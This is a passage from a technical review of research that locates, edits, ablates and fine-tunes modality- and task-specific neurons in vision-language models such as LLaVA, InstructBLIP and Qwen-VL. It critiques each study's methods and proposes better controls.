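Most of these scores depend on a single token, but a concept such as "fire hydrant" takes more than one. Schwettmann and colleagues used the first token when a noun had several. Here that token is "fire", which also begins "fire engine", so neurons that promote it may have little to do with hydrants.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, proposed a method that doesn't require a concept to match one token in the vocabulary. They describe the neurons for a concept as a fuzzy set, whose members can belong to different degrees. For example, a neuron might belong to "fire hydrant" with a degree of 0.9 and to "street" with a degree of 0.3. This suits polysemantic neurons, which can contribute to several concepts, better than a fixed cutoff that counts each neuron as either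 in or out.

Wang and colleagues also used these sets to adjust activations and report better performance on visual question answering. The improvement suggests that some neurons in the sets affect answers, but it provides little evidence about whether those neurons are used more for images than for text.

### The same fact from text and from an image

To compare neurons across input formats, researchers need prompts in each format that produce the same answer. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu and colleagues took facts from an editing benchmark and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each question in the three formats described earlier. They scored neurons with the same direct contribution measure that Pan and colleagues used.

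InstructBLIP's text-only and image sets overlap by about 0.02, which is small but above chance. If that figure is the share of neurons in common, the two top-1,000 lists share about 22 neurons, whereas two random draws of 1,000 from a decoder this size would share about three. In Qwen-VL, a VLM from Alibaba, the text-only and image sets overlap by around 0.3, so they are much harder to describe as two separate pathways.

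One of Fu and colleagues' examples, a question about which country the Angora rabbit comes from, suggests another reason for the low overlap in InstructBLIP. When the prompt names the rabbit in text alone, the top neuron promotes "England", "Australia" and "Germany". When the input includes the photograph, with or without the name, the top neuron promotes "hole" and "golf", which seem unrelated to the rabbit's origin. The model may have failed to retrieve the fact, in which case the ranking would pick up neurons unrelated to it. Fu and colleagues report that poor image recognition can lead the method to the wrong neurons. Restricting the comparison to facts that a model answers correctly in all three formats would remove much of this problem.

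Their editing experiments are a more direct test. They trained a small change to the output vectors of the top neurons in each set (20 in InstructBLIP, 40 in LLaVA) until the model gave a new answer. The method edits the text and image sets one after the other, so the scores after the first step show the effect of editing one set alone. The table gives the percentage of questions the edited model answered with exactly the new fact.

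| Neurons edited | InstructBLIP, text only | InstructBLIP, with image | LLaVA, text only | LLaVA, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text set | 88.7 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 25.8 |
| Image set | 86.7 | 84.0 | 63.9 | 88.5 |
| Both, in the better order | 96.3 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 91.1 |

In both models, editing the image set changed text-only answers almost as often as editing the text set did. This happened even in InstructBLIP, where the two sets share almost no neurons. Editing a neuron's output vector has no effect on a prompt where the neuron contributes nothing, so the sets are not separate stores, and at least some neurons in the image set must also contribute to text-only answers.

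Transfer is weaker in the other direction, with edits to LLaVA's text set changing only 25.8% of answers to questions with an image. Editing both sets also gave the best balance, which supports the method as a practical tool. But a trained edit can produce a new answer through any sufficiently active neuron, whether or not that neuron held the old answer. Editing an equal number of random active neurons would show how much the choice of neurons contributes.

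The failure that motivated the study can't always be traced to neurons either. With the editing method SERAC, InstructBLIP gave the new answer to 99.6% of questions with an image but only 28.1% of text-only questions. SERAC stores corrections in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide when they apply, so the gap can't come from editing the wrong neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no gap, at 99.4% and 98.2%, but it changed many unrelated answers. FiNE, which edits selected neurons, had a gap of 18 percentage points in InstructBLIP but only about 4 in LLaVA.

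Fu and colleagues' own edits also affected unrelated answers. On their similarity measure, where 100 means unchanged, these answers scored about 46 for the edited InstructBLIP and about 55 for the edited LLaVA. One failed edit, meant to add the fact that the common yellowthroat is a New World warbler, helps explain why selecting neurons by a word can go wrong. The neuron selected for the text question promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker", so the edit changed how the model handled the beginning of a word instead of its stored information about the bird.

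### What direct contributions leave out

Only neurons at the last position, where the model produces the word, can contribute to it directly. Neurons at the image tokens and the earlier words of the question can affect that position only through attention. They might detect the rabbit's ears, identify the breed as Angora, or pass on that the question is about a country, and still make no direct contribution to "Turkey". The ranking therefore favours neurons that write the answer after most of the computation that determines it has happened.

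The gradient score includes a neuron's indirect effects and the direct score doesn't, which probably explains part of the disagreement about layers. Schwettmann and colleagues found most of their neurons in layers 5 to 10 of 28, whereas Pan and colleagues found theirs mainly in the upper layers. The two studies used different models, but Pan and colleagues also applied both scores to the same church photograph in the 40-layer LLaVA. The top three neurons were in layers 9, 20 and 24 by the gradient score, and in layers 31, 34 and 39 by the direct score. Three neurons per score is a small sample, but the difference is consistent with this explanation.

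A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it may be close to zero for a neuron whose effect has levelled off, even though removing that neuron completely would matter. Another way to find earlier neurons is to condition attribution on the attention heads that carry information between positions. All these scores need to be checked by ablation, ideally including some low-ranked neurons, because ablating only the top-ranked ones would not show which important neurons the ranking missed.

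### Shared and separate neurons

Schwettmann and Pan report multimodal neurons, while Fang and Fu report modality-specific ones. Much of the difference comes from how they set up the search. In Schwettmann's and Pan's studies, every prompt contains an image and every score is for a word, so any high-scoring neuron connects an image to a word. Neither study ranks neurons on text-only prompts, so neither could have found a separate set of text neurons.

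Fang and Fu each compare two rankings of neurons. Some disagreement is inevitable, because rankings vary even within one modality. In Pan's test with five images of one concept, more than half of LLaVA's top 100 neurons could differ from image to image. Pan counted only neurons that appeared in all five lists, so the result isn't directly comparable with an overlap between two lists. A better baseline for Fu's figures would be the overlap between rankings from two text-only phrasings of the same question. If that baseline were 0.35 in Qwen-VL, an overlap of 0.3 between text and image would be little evidence of specialisation, but if it were 0.9, the same overlap would be strong evidence.

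Fu and colleagues applied the same definition to InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, so definitions can't explain why the two models differ so much. The researchers point to architecture. InstructBLIP processes the image through an extra module, the Q-Former, before it reaches the decoder, and its image set lies in earlier layers than its text set. In LLaVA and Qwen-VL, both sets lie mainly in the later layers. Poor image recognition could also produce a difference between models, and the golf neuron makes that explanation hard to dismiss.

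## Switching off modality-specific neurons

If some neurons in a VLM process images and others process text, removing one group should impair the model differently from removing the other. Huang and colleagues developed MINER to find modality-specific neurons, then removed them from Qwen2-VL, which accepts text, images and video, and from Qwen2-Audio, which accepts text and audio. Both use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model as the decoder.

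### How MINER selects neurons

MINER has four stages. The first sorts the input tokens into text, image, video, audio and "special" marker tokens. The later stages treat each set as if none of its information passed to tokens in the other sets.

Huang and colleagues support this with attention measurements from MSVD-QA, a dataset of questions about short videos. The order and number of tokens could explain why most attention stays within sets, even without any preference for tokens in the same set. If 1,000 video tokens come before 20 text tokens, the video tokens can't attend to the text, because it comes later. If every token divided its attention evenly among the tokens it could attend to, about 98% of the total would still fall within sets. The measured figure needs to be compared with a baseline like this.

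The second stage scores each neuron on each set of tokens. Three of the five scores are simple: activation probability, mean activation and maximum activation. These invented neurons show how the three scores can give conflicting results.

| Neuron | Activations on four image tokens | Probability | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Y | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 6 | 0.25 | 1.43 | 6 |
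| Z | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The mean puts Z first and the maximum puts Y first, while the probability can't separate X from Z.

The remaining two scores are means weighted by attention. One weights tokens by the attention they receive, and the other by the attention they give. As the formulas stand, though, both come out close to the plain mean, so MINER in effect has three scores. Attention weights already lie between 0 and 1, and the formulas put them through the softmax function a second time, so no token can count more than e, or about 2.7, times as much as another. If one of 576 image tokens receives half of the attention, its weight in the score is only about 0.3%, against 0.17% for each of the others. Consistent with this, masks based on the mean and on one of the attention scores gave identical accuracies to two decimal places in the experiments.

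The third stage adds up the scores over samples and datasets, which gives every neuron one total per modality. The fourth keeps the K highest totals, in one of four ways:

- Uniform: the same number of neurons for each modality in each layer
- Modality-uniform: the same number for each modality, from any layer
- Layer-uniform: the same number in each layer, for any modality
- Adaptive: the highest totals overall, with no quotas

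None of these stages compares a neuron's score for one modality with its score for another. A neuron that averages 6 on image tokens and 6 on text tokens can qualify for both, while one that averages 2 on images and 0 on text may qualify for neither. Huang and colleagues mention that overlap can leave them with fewer than K neurons. A "modality-specific" neuron in MINER is therefore one that is very active on a modality, even if it is just as active on others. This standard is looser than the one Xu and colleagues applied to LLaVA's neurons.

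### Removing 2% of the neurons

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues set the outputs of the selected neurons to zero for all modalities at once. They tested Qwen2-VL on four datasets: TextVQA (questions about writing in images), COCO captions, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions without images) and MSVD-QA. They selected neurons on every combination of these datasets, which gave 15 masks.

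The most damaging masks reduced the average score from 0.56 to 0.24 in Qwen2-VL and from 0.69 to 0.31 in Qwen2-Audio. Masking a random 2% of neurons had almost no effect. Three measures of the same captions make up half of the Qwen2-VL average. The table shows one of them, S-BERT, which compares the meaning of a generated caption with that of human captions.

| Neurons selected on | TextVQA | Captions | MMLU | MSVD-QA | Average |
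|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| TextVQA | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| COCO captions | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| MSVD-QA | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MMLU and MSVD-QA | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| All four | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

These results show that the model depends on at least some of the selected neurons, but they don't show which modality it uses them for. Every mask lowers performance on MMLU, but all of them include neurons selected for text.

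The MMLU mask is more informative because MMLU has only text and special tokens. Removing the neurons in this mask lowers the MMLU score by 0.10 and the TextVQA score by only 0.03, a slight sign of specificity. But it also lowers the caption score by 0.09, and each of the other three single-dataset masks lowers the MMLU score more than MMLU's own mask does. Removing the neurons selected on videos and questions about them lowers the MMLU score to 0.44.

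The Qwen2-Audio results are harder to reconcile with specialised neurons. The tests were MMLU, transcription of speech from LibriSpeech, and VocalSound, in which the model classifies sounds such as laughs and coughs. Switching off neurons selected on MMLU, which contains no audio, reduced the transcription score from 0.94 to 0.53, while switching off those selected on LibriSpeech reduced it only to 0.85.

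Every mask also reduced Qwen2-Audio's MMLU accuracy to 0.00 or 0.01. Guessing among four options would score about 0.25, so the model had probably stopped answering in a format the scoring program could recognise, a failure that many kinds of damage could cause.

Masks for Qwen2-VL did less damage when they were based on more datasets. The average remaining score was 0.37 for masks from one dataset, 0.39 for two, 0.44 for three and 0.46 for all four. Huang and colleagues had expected larger samples to give a better measure of neuron importance. They suspect that datasets with repetitive text interfere with the selection of neurons (every COCO image came with the same instruction), but they leave the question open.

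Most of the selected neurons lie in early layers, with a small group in the last ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the modalities converge mainly in the lower layers. However, they measured where activations are large, and a layer can have large activations without combining the modalities. Two of the four selection strategies also fix the number of neurons per layer, so the pattern can appear only under the other two.

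### How much the result depends on the recipe

Huang and colleagues also compared ten ways of combining the five scores under each of the four selection strategies. Accuracy after masking ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, while random masks left it at 0.89 or 0.90. Half of the 40 methods left accuracy at 0.86 or higher, and only three brought it below 0.80. Masking the neurons selected by an equal mix of all five scores, with no quotas, had no effect on accuracy.

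The result of 0.17 came from giving equal weight to the mean and the maximum, again with no quotas. Similar recipes under the same strategy did far less:

| Weight on the maximum | Remaining weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mean | 0.89 |
| One quarter | Mean and an attention score | 0.80 or 0.84 |
| One half | Mean | 0.17 |
| All | None | 0.85 |

If importance were spread thinly over thousands of neurons, accuracy should change gradually from row to row. A sudden drop in the middle suggests that a particular group of very important neurons happens to be selected when the weights are equal. Comparing the masks from neighbouring rows would identify these neurons.

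The size of the reported drop also depends on the share of neurons removed. Removing 1% had little effect and removing 5% nearly made the model collapse, so Huang and colleagues chose 2%, which is reasonable for studying partial damage.

Huang and colleagues also varied the replacement value, using 0, −0.1 and the lowest activation in the layer. Slightly negative values reduced performance further, whereas setting randomly chosen neurons below zero did not reduce it. They take this as indirect evidence that the selected neurons are important.

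A large effect from zeroing a neuron may also come from the choice of zero as the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is close to 6 on every token, whatever the input. It carries almost no information about the image, but later layers have learned to work with the constant amount it adds to the residual stream. Setting the activation to 0 removes that constant, and setting it to −0.1 moves it slightly further in the same direction. Replacing it with its average value, 6, would keep the constant and remove only the variation between inputs. If the model still worked after that, the whole network would depend on the constant, and the large effect of zeroing would be no reason to call the neuron visual.

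### Five neurons that break LLaVA

Some neurons do have this kind of general importance. Cen Lu, Yung-Chen Tang and Andrea Cavallaro looked for them in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the prompt "Describe the object in this image" with 300 images from each of ten categories, such as dogs, cars and cups. They then removed neurons in order of activation size, largest first, until the model broke.

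Switching off five neurons was enough to make the model collapse, and the same five did so for every category. Three are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30 of a decoder with layers numbered 0 to 31. For dogs, removing them raised the model's perplexity from 2.2 to about 8,800. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so the masked model had lost almost all ability to predict the text that the intact model writes. The collapse also occurred when the input contained no image.

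The number is five for neurons in the usual sense. The figure of four in the abstract counts positions in the output of the feed-forward layer, each of which sums contributions from all 11,008 neurons in that layer. Two such positions in layer 1 and two in layer 30 are also enough.

In InstructBLIP, whose decoder is also a version of Vicuna-7B, the same procedure required between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the category. Lu and colleagues describe InstructBLIP as more robust. But they ranked its neurons by activation multiplied by a gradient and ranked LLaVA's by activation alone, so part of the difference could come from the ranking. They acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of neurons.

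These five neurons are not specific to images, but only a test on text shows this. A careless test would classify them as visual, because they are among the most active neurons when the model processes a picture, and removing them destroys its performance on image questions while removing five random neurons changes almost nothing. Comparing against a larger random mask would not expose the mistake either, because a random 2% of the decoder's neurons would almost never include all five.

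MINER's scores are also higher for neurons with large activations, so they could select neurons like these. Such neurons can't explain all of MINER's results, because Qwen2-VL keeps an accuracy of at least 0.75 on TextVQA under 13 of the 15 masks, but they could explain some of the largest drops. To check, one could find the few neurons whose removal breaks text generation, exclude them from every mask and repeat the experiment.

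Damage to LLaVA's visual components had a different effect. When Lu and colleagues removed 17% to 30% of the neurons in its vision encoder, or 61% to 97% of the units in its projection, the model still wrote fluent text, with perplexity rising at most about fivefold, but its descriptions no longer matched the images. If the decoder contains neurons used only for images, removing enough of them should also produce fluent descriptions that don't match the images.

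### Testing one modality at a time

In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues used COCO captions to select neurons for text, special tokens and images. They switched off these groups separately and in combination while Qwen2-VL wrote captions. Performance fell further as they switched off neurons for more modalities.

This adds little evidence of specificity. Captioning requires both understanding the image and writing text, so damage to either ability will lower the score. Combining groups also removes more neurons, which alone could explain the larger falls. The experiment lacks a second task without images.

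A full dissociation test would add a text-only task, such as MMLU, and compare the effects of switching off image neurons and text neurons on both tasks. The two groups should be equal in size and exclude any neurons they share. Both tasks should use the same answer format, so that a model that only loses the ability to write "A" or "B" fails on both. The control neurons should match the selected ones in layer and typical activation, because randomly chosen neurons are mostly inactive and removing them has little effect. Fu and colleagues came closer to this design by editing their text and image sets in turn, but they changed the neurons' outputs instead of removing the neurons. Zhao and colleagues applied the same logic to cultures, and *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) identifies critical neurons separately for four tasks.

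Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on text-only models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using 46 tasks in four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons, removed their influence and tested the model on each of the other 45 tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5% when they came from different ones.

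| Domain of the removed neurons | Fall on other tasks in that domain | Fall in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues' method of selecting neurons probably helped. They wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by the difference in its activation between the two versions, multiplied by a gradient that estimates how much that difference affects the answer. A neuron whose activation is always 6 scores 0, even if removing it would badly hurt the model. In the ablation, they replaced each selected neuron's activation with its value from the other version of the problem, which also preserves any constant part. Using the mean or zero instead gave similar results,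 so the choice of replacement matters less once the selection has excluded neurons that are always on.

The same approach could work for VLMs. A researcher could show a model a red bus and then a blue one, ask for the colour each time, and look for neurons whose activations change in a way that affects the answer. After repeating this with many kinds of question, the researcher could remove those neurons and test whether the model still answers text-only questions. Han and colleagues' results make it more plausible that different groups of neurons in a decoder have different functions. But their domains are kinds of reasoning, and a VLM could use different neurons for each kind while still using the same neurons for a sum in a photograph and a sum in typed text.

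### Training selected neurons instead of removing them

If groups of neurons serve different functions, training only the relevant ones might also improve a model more than training the whole model. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MNAFT* on image translation, which means translating the text in a picture into another language. The name stands for "modality neuron-aware fine-tuning", but the method sorts neurons by language, separately within the vision encoder and the decoder, rather than by whether they respond to image or text tokens.

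The method scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient, much as Schwettmann and colleagues did, but it uses the gradient of the model's error instead of the gradient for a single noun. It keeps the most important layers and neurons, then measures how much each neuron's importance varies between translation tasks. It classifies neurons with low variance as general and those with high variance as language-specific. Li and colleagues trained both groups and froze everything else.

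On six translation tasks, the method gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B a higher METEOR score, which measures similarity to a reference translation, than any other fine-tuning method tested. On Chinese product images from the ECOIT dataset, the model scored 75.1 with this method, compared with 68.5 with full fine-tuning and 62.2 with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. The advantage was less consistent on BLEU, which counts matching word sequences. On one German-to-English task, the model scored 38.0 with this method and 38.4 with LoRA.

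Li and colleagues then tested parts of the method separately. The table gives BLEU scores for English-to-Chinese translation on the OPUS-MIT-5M dataset and Chinese-to-English translation on ECOIT.

| Neurons trained | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| General and language-specific | 60.7 | 54.6 |
| General only | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| Language-specific only | 52.8 | 42.7 |
| All neurons, without selection | 53.3 | 45.8 |

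Training only the selected neurons works better than training all of them, and training the language-specific group alone works better than training the general group alone. But the gain from selection could come from training fewer parameters, which often reduces overfitting regardless of which ones are chosen. Li and colleagues report no comparison with an equal number of random neurons, so their results don't show whether the gain comes from which neurons are trained or from how few. All six tasks are translation tasks, so they don't test whether freezing the other neurons preserves the model's other abilities.

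A more basic problem with the evaluation is that Li and colleagues selected the neurons using the same 100 items per task on which they later tested the model. The importance scores depend on the model's error on those items, so the test translations helped determine which weights the training could change. The researchers argue that this causes no leakage because the selection step doesn't change any weights, but with only 100 items, it might still raise the test scores noticeably. Selecting the neurons on separate items would avoid the problem and, by their timing, take only two or three minutes. A run with random neurons would take longer, but their training on ECOIT took only seven hours.

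## Comparing neurons across tasks

To call a neuron specialised for captioning, researchers also need to test it on other tasks. Such comparisons began with text-only models. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) gave the name "skill neurons" to neurons in the language model RoBERTa whose activations predict the right answer to a task, such as judging whether a review is positive. Adding noise to these neurons hurt performance on the task far more than adding it to random ones. Neurons selected on one sentiment task also mattered more for another sentiment task than neurons selected on other types of task did. *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs* (2024) describes similar ablations in two larger text models, Llama-2-7B and Bloom-7B1.

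### A study of image tokens, not neurons

Zhao and colleagues cite Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, as work on task-specific neurons in VLMs. The citation is misleading because Neo and colleagues study only one task, identifying objects, and never switch off or edit a neuron. Instead, they replace image tokens, decode the residual stream and block attention.

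In the first experiment, they chose COCO photographs in which the model recognised a small object but no longer did once noise covered it, so it wasn't guessing from context. They then replaced some of the image tokens with an average token and asked the model to describe the image, say whether the object was present, or answer an open question such as what is on the bed. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's correct answers that became wrong.

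| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own | 12.6 | 33 | 15 | 33 |
| The object's own and those next to them | 33.4 | 72 | 51 | 87 |
| Highest by a gradient-based attribution | 40 | 49 | 36 | 50 |
| Random | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Information about an object is therefore mostly in the tokens that cover it and their immediate neighbours. The filtered dataset has 4,318 images, but the LLaVA results for descriptions and yes/no questions may come from only about 40, because every figure before rounding is a multiple of 1/39, or of 1/41 for random tokens. A gap between 72% and 2% would be convincing even with that few images.

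The second experiment used the logit lens, which applies the vocabulary projection described earlier to the whole residual stream instead of a single neuron. On average, 23.7% of the vectors at the image positions covering an object decoded to the object's name in each image's best layer, which was usually a late one. The average was 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B, a smaller VLM. Feed-forward neurons may do much of this conversion from image vectors to words, but the experiment doesn't separate their contribution from that of attention.

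Neo and colleagues then blocked attention from the object's tokens and their neighbours to the last position, where LLaVA generates its answer. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 left 82% of the original performance, while blocking it in the first ten layers had no effect. Blocking it in every layer still left 67%, so the information can also travel indirectly, perhaps through the words of the question.

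These results help show where a VLM holds information about an object and when it collects that information to answer a question. Drawing conclusions about task-specific neurons would have required a second task and an intervention on neurons.

### Four tasks on the same photographs

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Qidong Wang, Junjie Hu and Ming Jiang collected 12,000 COCO photographs that already had human annotations for four tasks. They used every photograph for all four tasks, changing only the instruction. One photograph, for example, shows a cat standing on a shoe with a visible brand name.

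| Task | Instruction | Correct output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | What kind of animal is this? | cat | Accuracy |
| Reading | Transcribe the text in the blue box | MERRELL | Similarity in spelling |
| Captioning | Describe the image in one sentence | a sentence about the cat and the shoe | BLEU-4 |
| Retrieval | Does this caption describe the image? | Yes or No | Rank of the correct caption |

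For retrieval, the model judges 50 captions for each photograph, one correct and 49 similar but wrong. The score comes from ranking the captions by the probability of "Yes."

Wang, Hu and Jiang used 7,000 photographs to find neurons, 2,000 to tune a later intervention and 3,000 for testing. Separating these sets avoids selecting neurons because of chance features of the test images, a risk that Li and colleagues accepted in their translation study.

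### How HONES scores a neuron

The method, HONES (Head-Oriented Neuron Explanation and Steering), first identifies the attention heads that each task depends on. A head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer, each with its own way of selecting which positions to read from. The search follows Wang, Hu and Jiang's *V-SEAM* (2025), which identified heads that help or hinder a VLM's predictions. For each task, HONES keeps the top 30 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the top 25 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because masking more heads did little further damage.

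HONES then runs the model twice on each example, once normally and once with those heads masked, and compares each neuron's contribution to the correct answer. In outline, the score is

score(n) = [aₙ(normal) − aₙ(masked heads)] × (oₙ · u)

where u combines the vocabulary vectors of the words in the correct answer. In a gated decoder, the activation aₙ again needs the factor vₙ.

Rare words count for more in u. A word that occurs in d of the N reference answers has the weight

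log((N + 1) / (d + 1)) + 1

With 7,000 captions and natural logarithms, a word that appears in every caption has a weight of 1, and a word that appears in six captions has a weight of about 7.9. Without this weighting, neurons that promote "a" and "the" might dominate the ranking for captions.

Suppose neuron P contributes 3.0 to the answer normally and 2.9 when the heads are masked, while neuron Q contributes 1.5 and 0.2. Direct contribution, the measure Pan and colleagues used, ranks P first. HONES ranks Q first, with a score of 1.3 against 0.1, because more of its contribution depends on the heads' output. A neuron with the same activation on every input would score close to zero, so HONES avoids one of the problems with selecting neurons by size.

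Like direct contribution, the score can miss neurons that act through later neurons. If a neuron is in a layer before all the masked heads, masking them can't change its activation, so its score is zero however important it is.

### Masking the top 1%

Wang, Hu and Jiang masked the top 1% of neurons for each task and measured the relative drop, which is the fall in score as a percentage of the original. They did the same with neurons chosen by simpler methods. The table shows the drops averaged over the four tasks.

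| Selection method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.38% | 21.91% |
| Mean activation | 8.89% | 12.02% |
| Activation probability | 7.72% | 7.53% |
| Entropy of activation probability | 3.61% | 0.51% |
| HONES with random heads | 6.88% | 11.56% |
| HONES without heads | 5.33% | 8.21% |
| Random neurons | 1.21% | 1.97% |

The largest effect was on question answering, where LLaVA's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 47.4% and Qwen's from 67.5% to 42.9%. Retrieval was least affected, with drops of 7.4% and 5.4%. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 gave similar averages, 19.31% for HONES and 9.16% for mean activation.

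HONES depends heavily on choosing the right heads, since with random heads it did no better than ranking neurons by mean activation. Activity is still somewhat informative, because disabling the most active neurons did several times more damage than disabling random ones. But ranking by activity alone also selects neurons that respond strongly without affecting the answer, and misses neurons that respond weakly but do affect it.

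However, the baselines are cruder than their labels suggest. For each input, they first take a neuron's highest activation over all tokens. "Activation probability" is then the share of inputs on which that maximum is above zero, whereas MINER counts tokens. A neuron with an independent 1% chance of being positive on each token has a 99.8% chance of being positive at least once in a 600-token input. Many neurons will therefore score close to 1, and the ranking will barely separate them.

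The entropy baseline differs even more from the method it stands for. Zhao and colleagues calculate entropy across cultures and look for low values. *From Heads to Neurons* calculates the entropy of whether a neuron is on or off, and selects the neurons with the highest values. This favours neurons whose maximum activation over an input's tokens is positive for half of the inputs. If each input has 600 tokens and responses are independent, such a neuron would be positive on only about one token in 870. Removing neurons that are so rarely active unsurprisingly has little effect, and in some cases slightly improves performance. This result is therefore no reason to reject the entropy score used for cultures.

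On question answering, Wang, Hu and Jiang also tested methods that don't rely on activation alone.

| Selection method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |
| QRNCA, based on gradients | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| Patching groups of neurons | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| Direct contribution | 7.4% | 9.8% |

HONES's lead over the gradient method is much smaller than its lead over activation probability. HONES is also faster, taking about 8 seconds per example on LLaVA, compared with 47 for QRNCA and 82 for patching. The weak result for direct contribution is a reason for caution about the studies by Pan, Fu and their colleagues, which relied on that measure. Neurons that contribute directly to the answer word may be easy to replace if other neurons do the same.

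Masking the top 1% of neurons by mean activation reduced LLaVA's performance by only 8.89%. This is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' study, in which removing five neurons made LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse, because the mask should include those five. The two studies may have measured activation at different points in the gated layer, one before the multiplication by vₙ and the other after it. Checking whether the mask includes the five neurons would settle this.

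Larger units can also be active without being necessary. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) examines three mixture-of-experts VLMs, whose layers contain many small feed-forward networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them. Between 3% and 12% of the experts receive image tokens at up to five times the rate expected if tokens were spread evenly, and almost never receive text tokens. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a quarter of all image-token assignments go to these experts. Removing all of them changed average accuracy on eight perception benchmarks and a reading test by no more than one percentage point, about the same as removing equally many random experts. Like the neurons in the hypothetical Model A, these experts are selective but not necessary.

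### Three repeated figures

The averages above include some suspicious numbers. For the reading task, the drops from masking neurons chosen by activation probability, mean activation and entropy are 10.40%, 15.50% and −1.87% in both LLaVA and Qwen, although the models have different decoders and different starting scores. Three exact matches in the same column are unlikely to be a coincidence and point to a copying error or a shared calculation.

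The absolute scores don't resolve the question. Masking by activation probability lowers LLaVA's reading score from 0.5760 to 0.5161, a drop of 10.40%. Qwen started at 0.6580, and its four-task average implies a score of about 0.590 after masking, also a drop of about 10.4%. The two sets of results agree, but they would also agree if someone had calculated the absolute scores from the percentages.

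Leaving out the reading task changes the averages only moderately.

| Selection method | LLaVA, other three tasks | Qwen, other three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Mean activation | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| Activation probability | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Entropy of activation probability | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Random neurons | 1.1% | 2.0% |

HONES still does at least twice as much damage as any of the activation methods, so the main comparison doesn't depend on the doubtful figures. Those figures do matter for the comparison on reading, where HONES's drop in LLaVA is 19.0%, not far above the 15.5% for mean activation.

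### Shared neurons and task-specific neurons

Each task has its own list of top neurons, and a neuron can be on one list or several. Wang, Hu and Jiang divided the neurons into 15 groups, one for each combination of tasks, and masked the groups one at a time. Most of the neurons are on only one list. The table shows the relative performance drop on each task, in percent, first for LLaVA and then for Qwen.

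| Task tested | On this task's list only | Most damaging shared group | On all four lists | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 5.9 / 14.8 | 10.7 / 26.0 (with retrieval) | 1.4 / 4.1 | 0.2 / 1.3 |
| Reading | 6.5 / 9.2 | 9.8 / 12.5 (with question answering) | 0.2 / 3.9 | 0.8 / 1.7 |
| Captioning | 6.2 / 7.4 | 14.3 / 16.1 (with question answering and reading) | 3.9 / 5.3 | −1.1 / 2.3 |
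| Retrieval | 2.7 / 1.8 | 6.3 / 3.4 (with question answering) | 1.2 / 1.0 | 0.1 / 0.4 |

For every task in both models, the most damaging group of shared neurons does more harm than the task's own neurons, and it always includes neurons from the question-answering list. The researchers describe question answering as a hub that supports the other tasks. The neurons that appear on all four lists have a much smaller effect, so there is no sign of a universal set that every task depends on.

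The random sets contain as many neurons as the most damaging shared group, and their figures are averages over ten draws. Group size therefore can't explain the effect of the shared neurons. It also can't explain why shared neurons matter more than task-specific ones, since the shared groups are generally smaller.

The cutoff might explain part of that difference. In LLaVA, a neuron ranked 3,500th for reading and 3,600th for captioning counts as specific to reading, because only the top 3,522 neurons for each task qualify. The single-task groups will include many neurons that barely made one list, while a neuron on two lists is more likely to rank high on both. A fairer test would compare shared and single-task neurons with equal scores on the task in question.

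Wang, Hu and Jiang emphasise sharing, but their results also contain some of the best evidence for task-specific neurons in VLMs. The next table shows how removing each single-task group from LLaVA affected all four tasks. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Neurons removed | Question answering | Reading | Captioning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering only | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
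| Reading only | −0.5 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Captioning only | 0.5 | −2.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| Retrieval only | 0.3 | −2.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

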